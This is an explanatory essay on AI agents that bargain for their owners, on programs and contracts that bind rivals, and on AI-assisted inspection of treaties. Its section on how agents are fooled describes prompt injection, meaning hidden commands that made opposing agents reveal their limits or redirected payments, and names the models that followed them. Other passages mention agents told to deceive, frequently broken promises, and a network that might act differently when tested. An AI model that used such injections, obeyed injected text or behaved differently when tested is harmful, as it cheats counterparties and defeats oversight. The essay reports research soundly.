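The owners didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, that split is compatible both with no difference and with a fairly strong preference for Opus. Still, it would be surprising if people did notice, because someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't normally find out that a better agent would have got $65.

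This makes Krier's promise of a basic delegate for everyone less reassuring. He compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a slightly worse agent, unlike a slightly worse phone, loses its owner money each time it bargains with a better one.

A stronger model isn't always the better bargainer, though. Liang and Xu found that it was within OpenAI's range, where a buyer's share of the gain fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent when a smaller model replaced GPT-5.2 against the same seller. The pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27 per cent of the gain when selling to the other companies' best models. With the same company's models on both sides, the buyer got 70 per cent of the gain on average with Qwen, 50 per cent with Google's Gemini and 40 per cent with OpenAI's models. A firm that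 sells through Qwen could therefore earn less than it would with another model, without anyone intending it.

The owner's instructions can matter even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be and let the other side know. This setting accounted for 90 per cent of the variation their design could explain in how agents split the gain. A firm loses nothing by making its agent more patient than the firm really is, so all firms may end up doing it. When Liang and Xu removed the penalty for waiting, bargaining lasted longer.

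In Project Deal, by contrast, people who told their agents to drive a hard bargain got no detectable benefit. The two results are easier to reconcile if what matters is an agent's strategy and not its tone. A competition led by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT gives some support to this idea. An early version of the paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), describes 253 participants who wrote instructions for agents and about 120,000 negotiations between those agents, all running on the same model. (The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.)

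The best all-round agent was instructed to work out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted before it said anything. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, created more joint gain than almost any other agent and still took a large share for itself. Friendly agents did better than average on every main measure. Domineering agents took more when they reached a deal, but they created less joint gain. The agents had no memory of earlier encounters, so the competition doesn't show whether a reputation for friendliness would help an agent or invite others to bully it.

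### How easily agents are fooled

The agent that took the most for itself in the MIT competition cheated by using prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the AI reading it obeys them. The commands made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever an opponent then proposed anything worse, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" The person who wrote its instructions worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations.

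The other agents rated the attacking agent among the worst 4 per cent to deal with, and it didn't win overall because the competition counted those ratings. In a real market, it might face no penalty. The attack reveals what the deal is worth to the other side, which the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model try to keep secret, and the victim's owner would see only a disappointing price. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the best all-round agent had safeguards against giving away its plans.

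In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, adding text that posed as system instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini sometimes followed the most aggressive injections. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injection often sent every payment to the business that used it. The gap suggests newer and stronger models are harder to fool, but attackers can improve too, and people who can afford only a weak agent would be the easiest targets.

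Letting the owner approve each deal would catch some of these mistakes. Bansal and colleagues recommend human control where the stakes are high. Pei, a researcher quoted in Smith's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, goes further and advises people to use shopping agents only to look things up. But in the chip game, people lost most of the benefit when they insisted on reviewing the AI's moves. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts by default and the owner has a short time to veto.

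Automatic checks can prevent some bad deals without human attention. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and 0 per cent for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before a weak agent can sign. This would stop deals that leave the owner worse off than no deal, but it wouldn't prevent a sale at a low price that still beats no deal, such as the bike that sold for $38.

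## Programs and contracts that bind the parties

A swap of red chips for green ones happens at once, so neither player has to trust the other. Many agreements take longer: a customer pays a builder months before the house is ready, and a company that promises to test every model for six months needs its rival's trust throughout. A court can hold the builder to the contract, but rival states have no court to go to, and some sums are too small to sue over. In such cases, software might make promises credible.

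The simplest way to bind the parties is a deposit. Suppose the two AI companies from the testing example each lock up slightly more than 2 under a program that neither can change. If one company rushes its model out, the program gives its deposit to the other. Rushing against a rival who tests now brings slightly less than 5 − 2 = 3, so testing is better. Testing against a rival who rushes brings the rival's deposit, which is better than the 1 that both get if both rush. Each company therefore does better by testing, whatever the other does. Programmers call an agreement that carries itself out this way a smart contract. Its weaknesses are that it can take only money it already holds and that it depends on information from outside the computer, such as whether a company really ran its tests.

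Without a deposit, a company can't solve the problem by binding itself alone. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, a one-sided commitment never leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that bound itself to test would only guarantee its rival a payoff of 5 for rushing. Each company wants to promise "I will test if you do", but if each promise depends on the other, it isn't obvious that either company ever tests.

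### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player submit a program. The two programs read each other's code, and each then makes its player's move. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives his one-line program for the prisoner's dilemma: if the other program's code is the same as mine, cooperate, and otherwise cheat. Two companies that both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program cheats, and the company that switched gets 1 at best. Neither gains by changing its program, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The companies play only once, so they don't cooperate out of fear of later retaliation.

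But an extra space in the code turns cooperation into cheating. Two companies that separately wrote equally cooperative programs would almost certainly end up with 1 each.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version responds to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. With a small probability, say 0.05, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

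When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so eventually one does, and the chain ends there. Each program above it then copies the cooperative move, all the way back to the real game, where both companies cooperate and get 3. The chain is 20 levels long on average, counting the first, and goes past 100 levels only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

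A program that always cheats gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally and 1 the rest of the time, which averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2.

| Program facing Oesterheld's | It earns | Oesterheld's earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Oesterheld's | 3 | 3 |
| One that always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| One that cheats at random one time in ten | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| One that always cheats | 1.2 | 0.95 |

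Lowering the 0.05 would reduce what cheats earn but take more computing. At 0.01, a pure cheat earns 1.04 and the chain is 100 levels long on average.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the chain as a repeated game inside the computer. The chance of going one level deeper, 0.95 here, corresponds to *w*, the weight a company gives to the next round. So even companies that will never meet again can cooperate, because their programs simulate the repeated meetings in advance.

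The method breaks down with three players because each program has to simulate two others. With the same 0.05 probability of stopping, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level, and there is about a 95 per cent chance that they never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton fix this by letting all the programs at the same depth read the same random number, so that they stop together. Their method hides the depth itself, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real game.

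Another kind of program, studied in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, though it might seem that they would wait for each other until both gave up. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that the two programs cooperate. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, if a proof of it exists, the programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true, so Löb's theorem guarantees that there is a proof.

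Programs of different kinds don't always cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with some proof-based programs but not with a stricter one, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would almost always punish a program that always cheats. Oesterheld's program punishes such programs only 95 per cent of the time. If the stricter program requires 99 per cent, it cheats, and the two companies end up with the payoffs in the last row of the table, although both meant to cooperate.

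### Which program is really running

All these results assume that each side can confirm which program will make the decision, a requirement that DiGiovanni and Clifton name as an obstacle. A company could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. It could also run the published program and then ignore its decision, because an engineer can still release the model by hand.

Most of the behaviour of today's AI agents comes from a neural network, whose billions of numerical settings, called weights, are set by training. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) contrasts these opaque weights with ordinary code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes verify mathematically. The network's behaviour depends on how a huge number of weights combine with the particular input, so no line in them can be read as an instruction to cooperate. Someone with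 a copy can run the network on a given situation and see what happens, much as Oesterheld's program does. But this doesn't establish what the network will do in untested situations, and a network that can detect a test might behave differently outside it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained by different companies could understand each other's commitments unless the developers worked together. The companies would also have a commercial reason to refuse to share their models' weights, since anyone who has a model's weights can use the model.

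### Programs written by language models

One way round this is to have the network write a short program and let that program play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can do so. They first asked models whether each of 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse with programs that act partly at random.

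This might already be good enough to deter cheating. If an agent mistook one cheat in eight for a cooperator and cooperated with it, cheats would earn 1.5 on average, half of what they could get by cooperating. But nobody had written these 239 programs to fool a reader. Newer models should be better at reading code, and presumably also at writing misleading code.

In the second part of the study, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each pair rewrote its programs over ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous code before each rewrite. The researchers told some agents to score as highly as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. All three types generally did best against the honest agents. The honest agents lost a few points to the others, and the deceivers did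 not do much better than their opponents.

Little of this was the kind of cooperation Tennenholtz had in mind. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat doesn't need to read any code, but it works only when the same players meet repeatedly. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether language models could make a single promise credible.

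Honest agents also did less well in a harder game, in which players collect coins on a grid and taking the other player's coin costs that player 2 points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. Agents that simply maximised their score took over the coin game completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers.

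### Contracts between agents

People usually rely on contracts instead of trying to read each other's minds, and agents can do the same. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a board of 16 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that colour. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the corners. A player who arrives gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

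The players could promise to pay for each other's steps, but nothing made them keep these promises. Six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On average they failed to keep 32 per cent of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. Both players reached the goal in 60 per cent of games.

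Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, the contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and the game software made the payments automatically. A player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another, the contract was the conversation in which the players had agreed, and a separate language model decided whether the agreement covered each move.

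On the 20 boards where neither player could get through alone, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with the automatic contract, and only 46 per cent with the conversational one, even though it was enforced. A plausible explanation is that the agents relied too heavily on the conversational contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but these boards required four. The agents proposed 3.0 further deals per game to make up the difference with the automatic contract, but only 1.4 with the conversational one. When they turned a deal down under the conversational contract, they nearly always said that the contract made it unnecessary.

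The agents did worst at bargaining on the 40 boards where Red could get through alone and Blue could not. Suppose Red can take the shortest route, using 6 of its 16 chips and finishing with 70 points. Blue is one red chip short and gets nothing. If Red supplies that chip, Blue finishes with 75 points but Red drops to 65, so Red has no reason to help without something in return. A third kind of contract allowed players to promise each other up to 20 of their final points. Blue could have offered 10, and both would have gained, with Red finishing on 75 and Blue on 65.

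Without a contract, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they had played alone. The automatic contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but didn't significantly help Red. On 39 per cent of these boards, contracts over points gave points to only one player. An owner whose agent is in the stronger position would have good reason to check the contracts it signs.

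Most of the models played each board only once under each kind of contract, and stronger models now exist. A more basic limit is that the game software acted as a perfect court, because it tracked every move, held every chip and could take away all of a player's points. The results suggest that agents can make good use of an enforcer, but they don't show that agents can do without one.

Outside a game, Forethought would like AI adjudicators to fill this role. The parties would agree on an adjudicator in advance. In a dispute, it would read the contract, collect the relevant records, question both sides and, where possible, release money from escrow automatically. Either side could pay a small fee for a more thorough review or a larger one to involve a human, and could go to court as a last resort. Forethought concedes that current systems can't yet handle conflicting evidence about events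 in the physical world. The rulings would also have force only if courts recognised them or the contract could carry them out automatically. Such adjudicators could still save two firms in the same country a lot of money, but two rival states would have to rely on deposits again.

### Threats and the race to commit

In the contracts over points, Red came out 7.4 points ahead on average when it was the stronger player and made take-it-or-leave-it demands. Binding programs would make such demands much more powerful.

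Suppose company A goes first and submits a program that rushes half the time and tests half the time if B's program always tests, and otherwise always rushes. If B accepts, it gets 3 half the time and 0 the other half, or 1.5 on average. If it refuses, it gets at most 1, so it accepts, and A gets 4. The same split can be a program equilibrium if each company submits a program that plays its part only against the other's program and otherwise rushes. A company that switched to a different program would then get 1 at best. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes, such equilibria can produce any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. In this example, programs that read each other can therefore support any possible division in which both companies get more than 1, whether it is fair or unfair.

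B would have done better to make the same demand first. If both submit A's original program at once, neither program finds an opponent that always tests, so both rush and get 1 each. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself before the other does, perhaps before thinking it through. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. It is more dangerous when a clash means war rather than a low score.

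*Boomerang*, a post on an online forum, proposes a compulsory waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. When the period ended, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment depending on what the others decided. The two companies would see that their demands clashed while they could still back down. But the rule works only if everyone accepts it, because a company that could bind itself immediately by some other means would still gain by doing so.

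Blackmail would also become easier. Suppose a blackmailer can do 4 units of damage to a victim while losing 1 himself. Ordinarily the victim can refuse to pay, because the blackmailer gains nothing by carrying out the threat afterwards. But if a program will do the damage automatically unless the victim pays 3, the victim loses less by paying. The victim could protect itself by installing a program that never pays, as long as it did so before the blackmailer installed his and he knew about it.

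A player can also use a commitment to steer another player without threatening them. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses whichever of two paths, left or right, has the better guaranteed result. The other player truthfully reveals what it has committed to do if the cautious player goes left. The cautious player then goes left instead of right, and the other player's payoff is 3 instead of 2. The cautious player isn't cheated here, but the other player decides which of its true commitments to reveal and will choose the ones that suit it.

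### Secrets that are too dangerous to share

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that making bargaining easier can't secure every mutually beneficial deal when both sides have private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that binding programs could secure these deals, and their main example is the threat of war.

Suppose country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1. If country 2 refuses, they fight, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. Country 2 has a 30 per cent chance of winning if its army is weak and a 60 per cent chance if it is strong, and only country 2 knows which. A weak country 2 would accept 0.2, but a strong one would accept no less than 0.5. If country 1 thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the army is weak, offering 0.2 brings it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 on average, while offering 0.5 brings it only 0.5. So it offers 0.2,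 which leads to war one time in five. In that war, country 1 gets 0.3 on average and country 2 gets 0.5, so both would have preferred a split that gave 0.4 to country 1 and 0.6 to country 2.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army. When proof is easy to provide, economists expect anyone with good news to provide it, so others can infer that those who stay silent have bad news. But in this example the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack by surprise. Country 1 can get 0.3 by fighting, so it would never offer country 2 more than 0.7. If the surprise attack would reduce country 2's payoff by another 0.3, showing its strength would leave it with at most 0.4. Country 2 does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

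With conditional disclosure, country 2's program reads country 1's program first. It reveals the army's strength and the weak point only if country 1's program is sure to offer the agreed share and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can achieve any feasible outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it could get if the others set out to punish it. That includes outcomes with no avoidable war. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply here because in their model a buyer can't prove what an item is worth to him.

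Many secrets are hard to prove. Inspectors can count tanks, but a buyer who would pay $900 for a bicycle can tell his own delegate that his limit is $600, and the delegate would then report the false limit in good faith.

Reading a program might also reveal the secret stored inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate part of the program. Alternatively, copies of both agents could go into a secure box, where they could read each other completely but report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both countries would have to trust the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present-day institution or AI system is transparent enough for their scheme, which they offer as an ideal to work towards.

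### Promises by a ruler

A state can enforce other people's contracts, but usually nobody can make it keep its own promises to its citizens. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, uses this to explain why rulers keep policies that make their countries poor, even though Coase's reasoning implies that they should adopt better ones and take a share of the gains.

A simplified version of Acemoglu's model shows what goes wrong when a ruler can't commit to a tax in advance. Citizens can do taxable work, which produces 20 and takes 10 in effort, or untaxable work, which produces 8 and takes 4. If the ruler could commit to taking only 3, they would do the taxable work and keep 7, and everyone would gain. But he sets the tax after they have done the work, when he could take all 20. The citizens expect this, so they do the untaxable work, which leaves them with 4 and him with nothing.

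The ruler could offer to step down in return for a pension of 3 a year, but once he has given up power, he can't make the citizens pay it. In Acemoglu's model, the problem disappears if either side can bind itself. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem* and found that results improved when the two sides had more ways to commit, even if one side had more than the other.

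Acemoglu's historical evidence includes Korea, where income per person reached $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. Northern leaders may have believed in their policies at first, but Acemoglu argues that the failure was plain by the 1980s or 1990s and that they kept the policies out of self-interest.

A ruler may still keep his word if he expects to stay in power long. If he gives each year's income *w* times the weight of the previous year's, taking 3 every year is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which is at least as good as taking 20 once when *w* is 0.85 or more. A ruler who might lose power soon gives the future less weight and is more likely to take everything now. The bargain may even have to limit production, because a larger output is more tempting to seize.

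Krier admits that this problem is tricky. He answers that when agents' deals put a public price on things, it is "harder to steal what is clearly priced and publicly recorded". He would also have AI continuously audit public spending and look for corruption and for regulators who serve the industries they oversee.

These measures should help against officials who steal in secret. In the inspector's formula, they raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat. But Acemoglu's ruler takes the harvest openly, so *p* is already 1, and the citizens lack anyone who can impose the fine, *F*. Krier's proposal is therefore only a partial answer. It helps where voters, courts or rival politicians already have some power over the government, because better information lets them use it. A ruler who controls the police can switch the auditing software off or use it against the citizens. They keep the 4 from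 their fallback work only because he can't tax it, and software that recorded every transaction would help him find it.

A program in charge of the treasury wouldn't bind the ruler if he could seize the computers. He could leave a deposit abroad that another state's courts would take if he broke his promise. But if he cares only about this year, he gains 17 by taking 20 instead of 3, so the deposit would have to be at least 17, which is most of a year's output. An AI system that commanded the police and the army under fixed rules might hold him to his promise, but the citizens would then depend on whoever had written the rules.

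## AI inspectors and the verification of agreements between rivals

A program can hold two companies' deposits, but someone still has to check whether each company ran the tests it promised. Checking is harder between rival states, because inspectors often need to see the places a state most needs to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between inspection and secrecy is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They test the argument on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

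### Two requirements for a deal

The usual explanation for arms races is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse to remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. A deal requires inspectors who are likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but who don't learn so much that the watching state would rather use the information to attack.

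Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 2 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year, and success is worth 100. A year of cheating then brings 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 on average. The state also risks losing its arms deal, worth 10, which ends if the programme succeeds or if inspectors discover it first. If inspectors discover an unfinished programme with probability *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*), so *t* must be at least about 0.78 to deter cheating. But if any inspection with *t* above 0.6 would reveal enough for a successful surprise attack, no level of inspection can deter cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. The two states therefore keep arming, although both would prefer a deal.

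The states need inspectors who reveal less, so that the limit rises from 0.6 to above 0.78. More thorough inspectors wouldn't help here. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The problem does not arise with weapons that rivals can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain objected to inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

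### Iraq and the missile treaty

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to the sites they wanted to visit, including Saddam Hussein's palaces. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters.

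American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that this would have prevented the war. It is hard to know whether the war would have been prevented, because the American government already wanted Saddam gone. But recordings of Saddam's meetings support the claim about Iraq, since he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

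The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how inspection can succeed. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't count them reliably. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would learn about American radar and stealth technology.

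In the second round, the Americans proposed giving inspectors access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged that risk acceptable. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

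### An inspector that forgets

A sensor at a factory gate can detect missiles because they are large and have to leave the factory. To check what a weapons office has been doing, inspectors have to read its files, and a human inspector remembers what else was in them. A neutral third party could read them instead, but Coe and Vaynman point out that it might conceal violations by a side it favours, or that the other side's spies might infiltrate it.

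A trusted AI intermediary is an AI system that sees secret information and reveals only an agreed answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might work. The parties first agree on a model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' private data unsafely, but the company doesn't want the regulator to see its code. The model reads the code and the database, can output only YES or NO, and must retain nothing afterward.

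Both sides would have to be sure that the agreed model was the one running and that it couldn't send the data anywhere. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip and comparing an X-ray of the chip with its blueprints. They would put the chip in a metal cage that blocks radio signals and cut the power afterwards to clear its memory.

A single YES-or-NO answer reveals little, but twenty can pick out one location among a million, because each can halve the number of places left (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). A rival that could keep asking new questions could find a hidden base. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions and how often the inspector may answer them.

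*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) shows that forgetting can benefit even the party that forgets. Suppose a shop sells something to the same customer on two days. The most he would pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If the shop remembers him, he has a reason to refuse on the first day to avoid a higher price on the second. The shop then charges $30 on the first day, followed by $60 if he bought and $30 if he didn't, and earns an average of $45 over the two days. If he knows the shop will forget him, it can charge $50 each day and earn an average of $50 over the two days.

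Countries could benefit in the same way. Schlegel and Sun imagine two countries that send generals to inspect each other's weapons, negotiate a settlement based on who would win a war, and then forget what they saw. Each country could safely admit the other's general because he couldn't use the information later. AI agents in sealed hardware could take the generals' place. Schlegel and Sun only sketch this case. The settlement would still reveal something, since a country that got a large share of disputed territory would probably have a strong army, but it needn't reveal where that army was vulnerable.

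Forethought describes an AI auditor that both parties hire jointly. The auditor can ask for documents that seem to be missing. Along with its findings, it reports how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. After both parties get the report, the auditor's copy of the data is deleted. Forethought considers this the hardest of its six coordination tools to build and suggests starting with company audits, for example to check that documents withheld from a lawsuit really were confidential legal advice.

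Deletion also destroys evidence. If an AI inspector reports a violation and erases everything it read, the accused state can call the report a mistake, and nobody can check. The treaty could let human inspectors visit any site the AI flags, but that would expose the site's other secrets. A rival would then have a reason to cause false alarms at the sites it most wanted to see.

### What sealed hardware can do now

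The nearest existing thing to a sealed room is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read. Its most useful feature here is remote attestation. The user sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key stored in the hardware. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed software. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one. This hardware, which large cloud companies already rent out, partly solves DiGiovanni and Clifton's problem of knowing which program is running.

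Even the right program can leak secrets through its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that language models in sealed hardware leak this way, and built a prototype to prevent it. They trained the model to resist questions designed to extract private details, and added a monitor that rewords any answer that still reveals them. They report negligible leakage and a performance loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. The prototype can answer questions about private documents, search private databases, and find what several private lists have in common, but it has not been tested against a foreign intelligence service.

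The hardware has weaknesses too. Attackers can sometimes work out a secret from how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. Shumailov and colleagues warn about such attacks, and Duddu and He exclude them from the scope of their design. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues also wrote that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained after a session, so operators might have to switch them off and on again. If an agent keeps notes, a secret may also survive in its summaries after someone deletes the original. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tests for this by planting secrets in long conversations.

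In a pilot with Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, some of the code was proprietary and closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an institute that works on AI verification, knowingly accepted these limits, but two rival states probably wouldn't. The pilot's report estimates that the protection slows computing by less than 5 per cent and attributes most of the expense to legal agreements and code review.

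The model also has to get the answer right. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, each coloured with three colours, and asked whether any linked points shared a colour. When the model approved a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the correct ones. At that rate, an inspector would refuse to clear 86 out of 100 honest sites. Current models are far more capable. It may still be safer to have a model write the test and ordinary software run it, since Gemini was better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking it directly.

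### Checking agreements about AI itself

States might also want to check an agreement about AI, such as a promise to test powerful models before releasing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector has to confirm that a state describes its declared computing accurately and has no undeclared computing elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be enough on its own.

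| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Basic versions are common, but versions that could withstand a state need more research |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides record data passing between chips | Some could fit existing chips, but suitable taps and methods of analysis need development |
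| Sensors, such as power meters | Measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but spoofing and tampering are unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other or the records | Has precedents and needs little new technology |
| National intelligence | Spying reveals hidden work | Already in use |

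Inspectors could use power meters to detect undeclared work. For example, a data centre might draw 100 megawatts for a month. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a trusted computer and might estimate that all of it needs 70 megawatts, which leaves 30 unexplained. If their estimate could be wrong by 10 megawatts, the operator could hide a project that draws about that much power, though better estimates would reduce the amount it could hide.

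The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but they work only if some of those involved talk, contradict themselves or get caught. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They list the problems to solve but don't estimate in their summary how many years this will take. Negotiations can also be slow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, notes that the START nuclear treaty of 1991 came after nine years of talks.

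The chips in an AI data centre can train a banned model, but they also have many uses that nobody wants to ban, much as aircraft factories in the 1930s could build both civilian and military planes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology and keep its civilian benefits.

Rules on research would be harder still to verify, because a new training method may need only a few people and a modest computer. *Article IX* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would have each country set up a domestic agency to stay in contact with researchers in related fields and punish those who break the rules. But a government that wanted to cheat could order its agency to ignore violations, so other countries would still need informants or intelligence of their own.

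### False alarms

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites, and 5 of them violate it. A monitor catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant sites. On average it flags 4.75 of the 5 violating sites and about 100 of the 9,995 compliant ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real.

This monitor scores very well in the formula for deterring cheats with fines, because a violator is 94 percentage points more likely to be flagged than an honest site, but it would also leave the states about a hundred innocent sites to argue over. If it ran every month and its errors were independent each time, it would flag about 11 per cent of honest sites at least once a year. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal gets harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

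A second check of the flagged sites helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates. In the last row, the second check also repeats half of the first check's false alarms.

| | Violators flagged, out of 5 | Honest sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.75 | 100 | 5% |
| A second, independent check | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
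| A second check that repeats half the false alarms | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

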